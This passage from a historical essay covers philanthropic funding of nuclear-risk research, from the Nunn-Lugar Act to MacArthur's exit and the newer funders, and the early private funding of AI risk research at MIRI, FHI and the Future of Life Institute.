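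Hamburg's part in bringing people together is easier to see. One of Kutchesfahani's interviewees called him the "principal instigator" of the November meeting. But the participants already knew one another. *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy* quotes Hamburg's recollection that he, Perry, Steinbruner, Nunn and Lugar formed a steering committee on proliferation that met regularly. Carnegie and MacArthur also paid for week-long seminars where legislators met scholars, and Carnegie helped fund a series of Washington dinners. Nunn recalled that Carnegie had sponsored the Budapest conference, though he and Lugar elsewhere described it as an Aspen Institute event. Both may be right, since Carnegie supported Aspen's seminars.

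The earlier grants are the hardest to assess, because no one can point to a particular fellowship or conference without which the Act would have failed. These grants had kept the Harvard, Stanford and Brookings groups at work and helped them build contacts in Moscow. They may have mattered most, because the report and the meeting both depended on people whom foundations had supported for years.

### Would the law have passed anyway?

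Several things changed in the two weeks between Congress's rejection of the first amendment and its acceptance of a similar one. Carter gave his briefings, Lugar gave the proposal Republican backing, and the sponsors concentrated on weapons instead of general aid. Congress was also about to adjourn for the year. Supporters of the foundations compare the two amendments as if only the briefings had changed. Carter and Perry later wrote that not all the support at the breakfast came from concern about the weapons, and that Nunn had sworn Carter to secrecy about the senators' bargaining.

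They also wrote that the senators' staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter gave his first briefing, so it is hard to accept the Commonwealth Club's statement that a foundation-funded team from Harvard and Stanford conceived the approach in 1990–91. Like the Commonwealth Club, Open Philanthropy's (2014) notes of a conversation with Carl Robichaud describe the programme as having begun outside government. But before they saw the report, Nunn and Aspin had already proposed helping the Soviets transport, store and dismantle their weapons. Nunn may have picked up parts of the idea at earlier Carnegie meetings, but he had worried about badly guarded weapons since 1975.

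The report probably did more to persuade other senators. Nunn said it had "an astounding effect", and his aide Richard Combs recalled that it reinforced Nunn's own conviction and impressed Lugar. In a speech published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which he co-founded, Nunn called Carnegie's role "indispensable". Carnegie had helped him for years and the praise is generous, but it fits the sequence of events. Nunn had failed to persuade Congress with his own warnings, and a detailed study by outside experts made them more convincing.

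Kutchesfahani gives more weight to Soviet warnings. Between late October and mid-November, four Soviet visitors asked for American help in storing and dismantling the weapons. One of them, deputy minister of atomic energy Viktor Mikhailov, told a group of senators in about the last week of October that his country lacked the facilities and money. An American expert told Kutchesfahani that "none of this would have happened without Russian involvement". She also credits the visitors with changing the argument for assistance from charity to American security. Soskis finds this unconvincing because the security argument was already in much of the American research.

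The timing suggests that the Soviet appeals alone were not enough, since Mikhailov had spoken about three weeks before the Nunn–Aspin amendment collapsed. But he also visited Lugar in mid-November, at about the time of Carter's first briefing, so his warnings may have made the report more believable. In addition to an American's warning that the Soviet system might break down, senators could hear from a Soviet official that it already needed help.

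Foundations also had some connection to the Soviet visitors. Kokoshin, who had called Nunn to Moscow and later briefed senators in Washington, belonged to the network that Carnegie had built. Mikhailov had known American campaigners since May 1986, when he attended talks about letting the Natural Resources Defense Council monitor a Soviet test site, according to the *Christopher Paine Oral History* from Columbia University's AC4. Carnegie and MacArthur were among the council's backers. These contacts did not make Mikhailov an advocate of disarmament, and he later titled his autobiography *I Am a Hawk*. The White House already knew about the danger. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2013) include records of Bush and Gorbachev discussing the safe dismantling of warheads in 1991.

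Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the report, but almost certainly not as quickly. This seems right, because if the second amendment had failed, Nunn would have had to wait for Congress to return, by which time the Soviet Union no longer existed.

The effect of a delay of a few months is harder to judge. The programme spent its money slowly at first, which Nunn blamed on a cool reception from the Bush administration, the need to take funds from other Pentagon programmes, and disorder in the new states. If the law had passed in the spring of 1992, the first equipment might have arrived only a little later. But Nunn also thought the Act helped before much of the money arrived, because officials in the former Soviet Union paid more attention to security once they knew that Washington cared and funds were coming. If he was right, passing the Act in 1991 mattered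 more than the early spending suggests.

### What the programme destroyed

Soskis quotes Lugar's totals for the programme up to December 2009:

| Weapons or sites | Dismantled or eliminated |
|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | 7,514 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles | 768 |
| Sites for these missiles | 498 |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 651 |
| Bombers | 155 |
| Nuclear submarines | 32 |
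| Chemical weapons | 960 metric tons |

The warhead figure needs some care. The Lugar Center's *Lugar attends Pentagon ceremony to mark 25th Nunn-Lugar anniversary* gives a later total of more than 7,600 warheads but calls them "deactivated". American contractors separated warheads from their missiles and moved them to secure sites in Russia, so the total may include some that still existed. The political result is clearer, since Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all gave up the nuclear weapons on their territory.

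Blanton and Savranskaya write that none of the 250 warheads in Cheney's example went missing, and they give the programme much of the credit. Nunn also credited the many Russians who could have stolen weapons or materials but chose not to. The age of Ukraine's warheads added to the pressure to give them up. A 1994 Russian assessment predicted that Ukraine would eventually ask Russia to take them back because they were becoming dangerous to keep.

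The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in an early critique that the programme had done relatively little to stop proliferation and had spent money on converting arms factories and housing former officers. Nunn and Aspin had included both in their failed amendment. Congress authorised them for the following year's programme after Nunn, Lugar, Hamburg, Carter and Perry toured Russia and Ukraine in March 1992 on a trip that Carnegie subsidised. Perry's group at Stanford had been studying how the Soviet arms industry might help the economy recover. Foundation-funded research therefore also contributed to the part of the programme that Cato found least useful.

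Ukraine's disarmament remains controversial because Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Bill Clinton, who as president had pressed Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about it. Budjeryn, who has studied the decision for nearly a decade, believes Ukraine did the right thing at the time.

### Research before anyone wanted it

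Hamburg used to tell the groups Carnegie supported that he did not know when, if ever, anyone would use their work. Most of that work concerned the danger of war between two functioning superpowers. In 1988 Hamburg told Gorbachev that the Cold War could be over by the turn of the century. Nunn thought this might be a little optimistic, and neither he nor Hamburg expected the Soviet Union to disappear within four years.

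*Soviet Nuclear Fission* itself was written during the crisis rather than before it. Hamburg described it as "quick and dirty" work that produced a fairly reliable map of the weapons within a couple of months of the coup. A former member of Carter's staff told Kutchesfahani that Nunn's interest had sped up the project and made it more focused. Carter remembered having a study "but not yet the audience of people in power". That may describe the Senate as a whole, but Nunn was already looking for a policy while the Harvard team worked.

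The foundations had already prepared a group of specialists who could answer a new question quickly and whom a few senators trusted. In 1990, the foundations would have had difficulty justifying this work by listing its results. A funder that renewed grants only for progress towards a fixed goal might have stopped paying before the specialists were needed. Hamburg and his colleagues periodically asked whether Carnegie should leave the field, but members of Congress urged them to continue.

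The earlier support also helped after the law passed. Perry became secretary of defense under Clinton, Carter ran the programme as an assistant secretary, and Holgate joined the Pentagon in 1993 to work on it. Nunn said the programme gained much of its momentum when Perry took a personal interest.

These careers fit Parmar's picture of foundations building networks between universities and government. The case also gives some support to the view that foundations can back useful work before officials want it, because the White House was slow to act. But the work moved so quickly partly because the researchers already had access to people in power. A scholar without that access might have written an equally good report in the autumn of 1991, but would have had much more trouble presenting it to 16 senators at a breakfast meeting.

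## 1992–2026: The large foundations leave nuclear research

In the mid-1990s, four American foundations could make large grants for work on nuclear weapons: Ford, Carnegie, MacArthur and W. Alton Jones. Chris Wing, who joined Ford as a programme officer in 1995, lists them, along with the smaller but very active Ploughshares Fund, in the Wilson Center's *Interview with Chris Wing* (2023). By the end of 2023, only Carnegie among the four still funded nuclear work. The others left partly for reasons that had little to do with nuclear weapons, and none of them claimed that the danger had passed.

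### Ford and W. Alton Jones

Ford's programme widened before it ended. According to the Wilson Center's *Interview with Geoffrey Wiseman* (2023), Wing's predecessor worked on new concepts of security, arms control and disarmament, and international organisations, especially UN peacekeeping. When Wing arrived, some influential people in American foreign policy thought nuclear weapons were becoming less important, and Ford had not hired her to work on them. She kept them in the programme because she had studied American and Soviet nuclear doctrine and didn't believe the problem had gone away, but her budget now also covered work on regional conflicts and US military spending. Ford later left the field and turned towards education and social justice in the United States.

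The W. Alton Jones Foundation had a more radical goal. Its president, Patricia Edgerton, the daughter of the oil executive who founded it, believed passionately in getting rid of nuclear weapons. George Perkovich ran its nuclear programme from 1990. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with George Perkovich* (2023), he contrasts her trustees, whom "no one in Washington ever heard of", with the former governors and other famous people on the boards of Ford and Carnegie. The contrast supports Parmar's view that a foundation's board matters a great deal, since a board of outsiders chose a goal that the others avoided.

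Perkovich still gave some of the money to familiar people, including Morton Halperin. In the early 1960s Halperin had thought protected missiles safer than disarmament, but by the 1990s he was working on how to reach zero nuclear weapons. Perkovich suspected that Halperin's "zero" meant keeping about 50 weapons in reserve. Another grantee, Rebecca Johnson, later co-founded the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN).

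Onderco writes that Ford and W. Alton Jones withdrew because they saw few chances for charitable money to change policy. Perkovich gives a different account of Jones, in which the foundation decided in early September 2001 to split up and close, and made its last grants over the next couple of years. Asked whether the trustees felt that the job was done, he said no and explained off the record what had happened. The foundation's main interest was the environment, so its closure is weak evidence about the prospects for nuclear work. But the field lost a large funder with one of the few boards that wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

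### Ted Turner and nuclear terrorism

In the same year, Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, set up the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) with Sam Nunn. Turner had consulted Perkovich while planning it, and Perkovich worked there half-time for about six months after leaving Jones. NTI mostly runs its own projects and raises money from others, including the governments of Canada and the Netherlands, which rely on American nuclear protection. Turner's money therefore created a strong new institution but did not replace the grants that universities and small groups had received from Ford and Jones.

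The attacks of 11 September came about a week after the Jones decision, and many experts turned to the danger of terrorists obtaining nuclear material. Some activists later called this a deliberate distraction from disarmament. Perkovich thinks it did distract people, but mostly unintentionally. Terrorism was a real worry, and governments could act on it by hiring guards, building fences and tightening export controls. Because hardly anyone objected to these measures, officials found the subject attractive and Perkovich found it boring. Leaders could announce progress without addressing the rivalries that make states want nuclear weapons. The same features probably appealed to foundations that wanted visible results.

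### Hewlett's time-limited programme

The Hewlett Foundation of California entered the field in 2008 with an exploratory programme. According to *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), an evaluation by the consulting firm ORS Impact, Hewlett always meant the programme to be temporary but set no end date. It extended the work in 2011 and made its last grants in 2014. Onderco attributes the exit to a lack of measurable progress on policy. That may explain the timing, but Hewlett would probably have left eventually.

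Programme officers were also growing tired of the work they funded. Emma Belcher, who joined MacArthur in 2011, recalls in the Wilson Center's *Interview with Emma Belcher* (2023) that she and her counterparts elsewhere kept seeing the same kinds of studies, which were presented at some briefings and then put aside. Five funders responded by starting N Square, an organisation meant to bring in new ways of working. N Square's *After Eight* names them as MacArthur, Hewlett, Carnegie, Skoll and Ploughshares. The organisation recruited marketers, neuroscientists and lawyers, among others. Belcher considers it the most effective project she took part in at MacArthur. She also says that pooling the money protected each officer from bearing the blame alone if the experiment failed. If officers at five of the largest funders needed that protection, foundations were less free to take risks than the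 comparison with venture capital suggests.

### MacArthur's $100 million bet

The MacArthur Foundation counts nearly 2,000 nuclear grants over four decades, worth roughly $550 million, or about $275,000 each on average. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* implies a slightly higher total of about $590 million, with $460 million before 2015 and the rest from later programmes.

After the Cold War, MacArthur kept funding security research but widened it to include migration, refugees and sustainability. In 2002 it offered universities start-up money for posts for scientists to work on security policy, provided that the universities kept paying for them afterward. Many used the money for existing posts, though Cornell created a new one.

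Around 2014 the board decided that MacArthur worked in too many areas, more than 20, and should spend more on fewer. It asked each team to name one problem whose solution would make a big difference. Belcher's team chose highly enriched uranium and plutonium, because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without one of them. President Obama had made securing these materials a priority, and scientists at Princeton and elsewhere were already doing good work on them. The resulting programme was one of several time-limited "Big Bets". Its staff aimed for a stronger system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and, by 2030, a negotiated agreement to end production of the materials and eliminate the stockpiles.

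According to ORS Impact's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020), MacArthur made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations under this strategy between October 2014 and June 2020. Belcher sometimes felt "hamstrung" by how narrow the strategy was. It excluded ICAN, for example, which was campaigning for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The United Nations adopted the treaty in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Belcher admits that she had partly accepted Washington's view that the campaign would fail. Ploughshares funded ICAN instead, and the two foundations often referred applicants to each other when the other was a better fit. This is the pluralism that Reich had in mind, in which an applicant refused by one foundation can still succeed at another, provided there are several to ask.

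Donald Trump's election upset the plan because, as president, he questioned the agreements that MacArthur's staff had expected to build on. In 2017 the board let the staff spend more on protecting the existing system. ORS Impact found that this changed the amounts spent but not the programme's methods or expected results. MacArthur also stopped funding work on security between India and Pakistan, two nuclear-armed neighbours that had fought each other, because the work no longer fitted the strategy.

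### The decision to leave

ORS Impact credited the grantees with useful research and with contributing to decisions in several countries. The grantees had helped make the case for closing a plutonium plant in South Carolina and for studying whether American submarines could run on less dangerous fuel. They had also kept unofficial talks going while official relations worsened. But the evaluators called much of this progress "palliative", meaning that it slowed a decline. The United States had left the Iran nuclear deal and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The evaluators saw no clear path to the goals for 2025 or 2030, and thought the plan itself might be partly at fault, because it included no explanation of how better-informed officials would lead to a global agreement.

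The evaluators thanked the grantees for being "patient with the limits of our nuclear knowledge", and Belcher remembers spending a lot of time educating them. Their main finding was still reasonable, because in 2020 a global agreement by 2030 looked very unlikely. It's much less clear that this was a reason to leave the field. The MacArthur Foundation says the evaluation covered only this strategy and its deadlines, and was one of several things the board considered.

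In 2021 MacArthur announced it would end its nuclear grantmaking in 2023. The foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* explained that it saw no way to reach the strategy's goals in time. Belcher had moved to Ploughshares during the review and took no part in the decision. She thinks a foundation should change its strategy when the strategy fails on such an important problem. Michael Krepon, whose Stimson Center had long received MacArthur grants, was harsher. His *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* complained that MacArthur had set the field a new "test", found that countries still produced fissile material, and moved on to homelessness, which he said would also persist. He thought the field's help in avoiding disasters, such as nuclear explosions and stolen weapons, mattered as much as its treaties and cuts in arsenals, and he counted every year without such a disaster as a success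 for grantmaking.

Krepon's standard is too easy to meet, because every year without a nuclear war counts as a success whether or not the grants contributed to it. MacArthur could at least fail to meet its goals, but they depended on governments that no grantee could control, and their deadlines left little room for a change of president. Carnegie's grants to the specialists whom Nunn needed in 1991 might have failed a similar test. A fairer test would have been whether MacArthur's grantees were producing proposals that a willing government could use, and ORS Impact found that they were.

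A better evaluation might only have delayed the exit, because MacArthur meant all its Big Bets to end eventually. The nuclear programme received $130.2 million in total, compared with $458.7 million for climate, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*.

Belcher told the Wilson Center that foundations increasingly wanted short-term, measurable results, so they funded projects with a specific question and an observable answer. Small organisations took the money because they had little other funding. These grants were poorly suited to larger questions, such as how to make agreements last for decades. She puts most of the blame on the foundations.

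### What the last $30 million bought

MacArthur spent roughly $30 million more between 2021 and 2023, through 52 grants. It had four aims: to bring new people into the field, to challenge deterrence theory, to study the security risks of expanding nuclear power as a response to climate change, and to keep some core organisations going. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that the first $21.3 million went to 28 organisations. The largest share, $9.2 million, supported established groups such as the Stimson Center and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. To bring in new people, MacArthur supported Stanford's security centre and Girl Security, among others.

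MacArthur funded a research network to challenge deterrence theory. The network included the London think tank Chatham House, Harvard's Managing the Atom group, and the Horizon 2045 project. Some of MacArthur's earlier fellows had questioned the field's doctrines, but a dedicated network was a more direct challenge. MacArthur had only three years of grants left, and new theories usually take longer than that to develop, let alone to influence a government. The network would therefore need another funder just as its members were starting to publish.

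According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis*, a more diverse group of scholars and organisations now works on deterrence, and many of the core organisations made progress in finding other funding. The evaluators also concluded that the programme had ended at a "sensitive moment", when nuclear risks were unusually high. Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022 and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

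### MacArthur's share of the field

The best estimate of how much funding was lost when MacArthur left comes from Alexandra Toma, who led the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) used the group's grant data to estimate that private donors gave about $47 million a year to work on nuclear issues. MacArthur gave an average of about $15 million of this a year between 2014 and 2020, or roughly a third. Inside Philanthropy reports that MacArthur's Big Bet paid out about $20 million a year. If that is right, and if other donors gave the remaining $32 million in Toma's total, MacArthur's share was closer to two fifths.

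Toma expected the shortfall to be much smaller than $15 million because Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on reducing catastrophic risks, planned to give about $10 million a year. The total would then fall only to about $42 million after 2023. She put US government spending on nuclear weapons at $63.4 billion a year, about 1,500 times as much.

The totals understate the damage to particular groups. MacArthur had supported several organisations with few other large funders, and Toma expected a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". She was arguing for more donations and had a grant from a fund run by Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity. But even if her forecast was too gloomy, her point about the groups' dependence on MacArthur holds, because a new donor with different interests may not support the same people.

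### Money from arms makers and governments

Nuclear policy research always had outside donors besides foundations. In *No such thing as a free donation*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) examined who funded the world's leading foreign policy think tanks. They combined the top 40 in each of two categories of a University of Pennsylvania ranking, which gave them 53 institutions. They then dropped seven that published too little about their donors and one that worked mainly on corruption. They searched the remaining 45 institutions' annual reports and donor lists for money from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems and from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence.

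| Donors listed | All 45 think tanks | Top 10 in each category |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons contractors | 58% | 80% |
| Governments that rely on nuclear deterrence | 91% | 90% |
| Both | 56% | 70% |

The two researchers report that all 45 took money from at least one of these sources, but their percentages account for only about 42 (58% plus 91% minus 56% is 93%). The other three may be among the nine institutions that belonged to such governments or were formally linked to them. The overall pattern doesn't depend on these three.

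The government category is also broad. It covers 39 states, most of which have no nuclear weapons of their own. A grant from Norway's foreign ministry counts, for example, because Norway belongs to NATO. The contractors' donations are easier to interpret. In 2018 the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington listed between $1.6 million and $3.6 million from 11 contractors. The London institute that Ford helped launch in 1958 listed at least $732,000 from ten, and Brookings listed at least $310,000 from four.

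Egeland and Pelopidas then interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four grant managers. Two of the managers had worked for governments, one for a contractor and one for a foundation. The contractor's manager said the company paid to improve its brand and hoped that recipients would think twice before contradicting its interests. "I'm not that interested in the research and analysis they produce," the manager added. A former foreign ministry official said the main deterrent was the ability to refuse future grants.

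All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves, and all considered it a problem for the field. One said they had "all the time" avoided topics that donors or managers would dislike. Direct interference was rarer. One former researcher had resigned after a director cancelled a project, reportedly under pressure from its main funder. Another described a think tank that closed when a government withdrew its funding after critical work on deterrence.

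Egeland and Pelopidas think that the choice of whom to fund matters more than either kind of censorship. Donors support people who already hold acceptable views, and those people can then write exactly what they believe. Parmar makes nearly the same argument about foundations. Egeland and Pelopidas include foundations in theirs, and describe the large ones as wary of seeming partisan or controversial.

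The interviews show how money can influence research, but not how often it does. The researchers chose some interviewees at random and others deliberately or through recommendations, and did not intend the sample to be representative. They did not compare the publications of think tanks that took this money with those of think tanks that refused it. The donor lists often omit exact sums and rarely show whether a donation supported nuclear work or something else, such as a trade programme. Egeland and Pelopidas acknowledge in a shorter article that some donations made up only a small part of a think tank's budget, and that close relations with governments or companies can sometimes help an analyst. Responsible Statecraft's headline *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) is fair if it refers to how common the money is, but the evidence that the money changes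 what think tanks publish is much weaker.

Think tanks usually reply that they don't depend on any one donor. One of the interviewed analysts agreed that having many donors made researchers freer, but another thought it made them write bland reports that would offend nobody. Egeland and Pelopidas answer that even a small donation can decide whether a think tank keeps a member of staff, which is plausible for a small institution but less so for Brookings.

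They expected MacArthur's exit to give governments and arms makers more influence. Suppose a think tank receives $300,000 a year from a foundation and $700,000 from governments and contractors. If the foundation leaves, the share from governments and contractors rises from 70% to 100%, even though they pay no more. An analyst who wants to criticise deterrence then has no likely sponsor. This remains a prediction, because the donor data date from around 2018 and the interviews ended in 2021. The prediction probably fits large general think tanks best. Small specialist groups that relied mainly on MacArthur's money may have shrunk instead, which would also leave fewer critics.

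### Who pays in 2025 and 2026

Toma's projection of about $42 million a year is still the best guide to total private funding. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, the largest of the old foundations still in the field, lists recent grants of $800,000 to Princeton for technical research on arms control and $600,000 to Harvard for work that includes deterrence. Ploughshares supports both experts and activists. The Stanton Foundation pays for fellowships for young researchers and, according to an interview with the Wilson Center, does not promote any policy of its own. The newer donors are Longview and Founders Pledge. Carl Robichaud, who runs Longview's nuclear programme, previously led Carnegie's nuclear grantmaking, so the change of funders has not brought in entirely new people.

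In April 2025 Carnegie, Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens announced a joint fund, the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reports that the money would last two years. At about $5 million a year, the fund is a third the size of MacArthur's old programme, and its members might have given some of the money anyway. The Global Challenges Foundation had joined by the time of Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026).

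The consortium's first call drew nearly 500 applications. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026), the members chose 12 projects and gave them $5.44 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals at more than $68 million, so the consortium could pay for about 8% of the work it considered promising. Because the members choose together, a rejected applicant has been turned down by several of the remaining funders at once, whereas Belcher, at MacArthur, could still have passed the proposal to Ploughshares.

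The rise of AI does not explain why the large foundations left nuclear research. Ford, Jones and Hewlett left before AI risk attracted much philanthropic money, and MacArthur's spending on AI grew only after it had decided to leave. AI may still have made their funding harder to replace, since donors worried about global catastrophes can now choose between the two subjects. The published funding totals can't show whether it did, because they don't record what donors would otherwise have given to nuclear research.

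AI has had a clearer effect on what the remaining money pays for. Longview's first priority in 2026 is "future-proofing nuclear deterrence". Under that heading it funds research on how AI-enabled targeting, missile defence and weapons in space affect strategic stability, with a particular focus on AI. Its second priority is managing competition among the nuclear powers now that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, has expired. Researchers in MacArthur's last network, however, had begun to ask whether security should rest on deterrence at all, a question that fits less easily into a programme for keeping deterrence stable as technology changes.

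## 2000–2022: From a few private donors to one dominant funder of AI risk research

In 2000, research on risks from advanced AI had one small institute, founded that July, while nuclear risk research already had university centres, endowments and support from several large foundations. For about fifteen years, AI risk research relied mainly on gifts from a few people who had grown rich in technology. Then Open Philanthropy, which directed the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, decided the subject deserved far more money. By 2018 it was the main funder of several of the field's best-known groups.

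### The Singularity Institute's donors

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded to build the technology it later warned about. Its founders were Eliezer Yudkowsky, a 20-year-old writer with no university post, and Brian and Sabine Atkins, who supplied the early money. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its first stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 the institute began designing a programming language for this purpose, but it cancelled the project two years later. By then Yudkowsky had concluded that a machine much cleverer than people would not necessarily share their morality, so friendliness became a research problem. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

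Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 of other people's gifts to the institute in the winter of 2005–06, and he and his foundation supported it until 2015. Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype, made a similar offer with another donor in 2010. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists totals of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation and $1,631,447 from Tallinn. These were small sums for such an ambitious organisation. In 2009 it also lost $118,803 to theft, more than Thiel had first offered to match.

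The donors funded much besides research, including annual conferences called the Singularity Summits. In April 2013 MIRI announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematics. Much of the mathematics concerned idealised agents, which are imaginary reasoners with precise goals and as much computing power as they need. Decision theory is the study of what such an agent should choose, for example when another agent can predict its choice.

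MIRI's workshops on logic and reflection dealt with a related puzzle. Suppose a program acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it must decide whether to build a more capable successor that uses the same rules of proof. To approve the successor, it has to trust that whatever those rules prove is true. But results in mathematical logic show that a consistent system of this kind can't establish its own reliability in general. The mathematicians wanted to know what weaker form of trust would be enough. The question was precise, but it concerned machines that nobody knew how to build, and an answer might not apply to the ones people eventually built.

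Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, published his reasons for not recommending the institute in May 2012. One was that advanced AI might first appear as a tool for answering questions, well before anyone built an agent that pursued its own goals. His refusal did the institute little immediate damage because Thiel and Tallinn were still funding it.

### James Martin and the Future of Humanity Institute

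Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had a donor with much broader interests. In June 2005 James Martin, who had helped bring computing into business and government, gave the university £60 million for a new interdisciplinary school. Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005) reports that he complained that university researchers had become too specialised. He wanted them to think about future threats and opportunities, such as global warming and shorter working hours. A notice from the Institute for the Future quotes him as concerned about problems that "could threaten the future of humanity itself".

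The school funded FHI from 2005 to 2015. The institute's philosophers, led by Nick Bostrom, made AI a central subject, although Martin had not asked for a programme on it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that AI might improve very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible might then turn the Earth into paperclips by pursuing its goal exactly as given. He and Vincent Müller also asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Many gave at least a 10% chance of this within ten years.

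Martin's gift therefore resembles the early MacArthur programme, which left room for subjects its founders had not chosen. It also shows that a leading university would house this research if somebody else paid, though few others would pay. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 report on the field, found that MIRI and FHI each had about $1 million a year. MacArthur was then giving about fifteen times as much to nuclear work.

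Public agencies had understandable reasons not to fund this research. They usually ask established scientists to review proposals, and few established computer scientists had thought about superintelligence. There was also no machine to experiment on and no customer for the results. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that the culture and institutions of AI research gave researchers little incentive to study the subject, and that interested government funders seemed to work under heavy constraints. This part of the history fits the favourable view of foundations, since private donors supported the work years before governments wanted it. But MIRI's preference for formal logic also reflected the tastes of a small community, and its donors had little reason to look for other approaches.

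### Elon Musk's gift

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer group near Boston that Tallinn had helped found, tried to bring in mainstream AI researchers. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The signers included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Elon Musk then pledged $10 million, explaining, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (FLI, *$11M AI safety research program launched*).

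Open Philanthropy noticed that the letter was broad enough for people to sign without believing that anyone might lose control of a superintelligent machine, but under its reasoning no reading of the letter could have counted against the cause. It wrote that if the signers had that danger in mind, their support was a reason to take it seriously, and if they didn't, their failure to examine the question was itself a reason for concern.

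The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered about $6 million of Musk's money in a first competition. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes a process modelled on that of the big American science agencies. Applicants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, or up to 1,000 for a new centre. A panel invited the best applicants to submit full proposals, which outside experts reviewed in confidence before a second panel ranked them. Projects had to make AI safer or more beneficial, and work aimed only at making it more capable was ineligible. The organisers expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on education, and 15% on law, ethics and economics.

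The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also wanted to avoid duplicating other funders. It wrote that a strong candidate for one of its grants would generally be a weak one for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Pentagon's research agency DARPA or a company laboratory. Nearly 300 teams applied for about $100 million in total. In July 2015 FLI announced about $7 million for 37 projects, or about 7% of the amount requested.

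Open Philanthropy, then still part of GiveWell, added $1,186,000 to fund strong proposals that Musk's money would not cover. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how closely its staff followed the competition before deciding how much to give. Dario Amodei, an Open Philanthropy adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those received grants. The staff believed the ten would probably have dropped out without him. Open Philanthropy provided about a sixth of the money, but it affected which questions the panel considered well before it had paid anything.

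### What the 37 projects did for the field

The winners included people whom machine-learning researchers already respected. Tom Dietterich, president of the field's main American association, received money to study how a learning system could detect situations its designers had not foreseen. Manuela Veloso, a past president of the same association, worked on systems that explain their decisions. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, led one of several projects on inferring people's values from their behavior. These questions overlapped with MIRI's worries but also applied to existing systems, so a computer scientist could work on them without accepting Bostrom's forecasts.

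The older groups also received funding, including a grant to MIRI and $1.5 million, about a fifth of the total, for a policy centre that Bostrom was to lead. Some awards were much smaller. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that her forecasting project had received $49,310. Together with $8,700 from FHI, that money would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

After a year and a half, the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. But Open Philanthropy's staff had become more worried that some researchers had relabelled work they would have done anyway. They thought that eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and that these people would probably have pursued similar projects without the grants. The staff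 considered four projects especially likely to help the field grow and identified nine more that they might have funded themselves. Together, these promising projects made up about a third of the grants, though the staff had fairly low confidence in their judgements because they had not studied the projects in depth.

Small budgets may have kept out some of the researchers FLI most wanted to fund. Reviewers told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Many three-year projects ended up with about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. Several strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. GiveWell thought this might partly explain why the winning projects included little work on deep learning, the method behind most of the AI systems that later caused alarm.

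The competition's clearest effect was to make AI safety a more reputable subject. Established researchers could now apply for money to study it and publish the results in ordinary journals and conferences. There were also signs of influence on public agencies. An NSF official contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for including language similar to FLI's in one of the agency's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy suspected that a DARPA programme on explainable AI was also connected, but had no specific evidence.

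### How Open Philanthropy arrived at AI

Open Philanthropy judged possible causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. In 2016 Karnofsky, by then its head, used these criteria to explain why AI would become a major priority.

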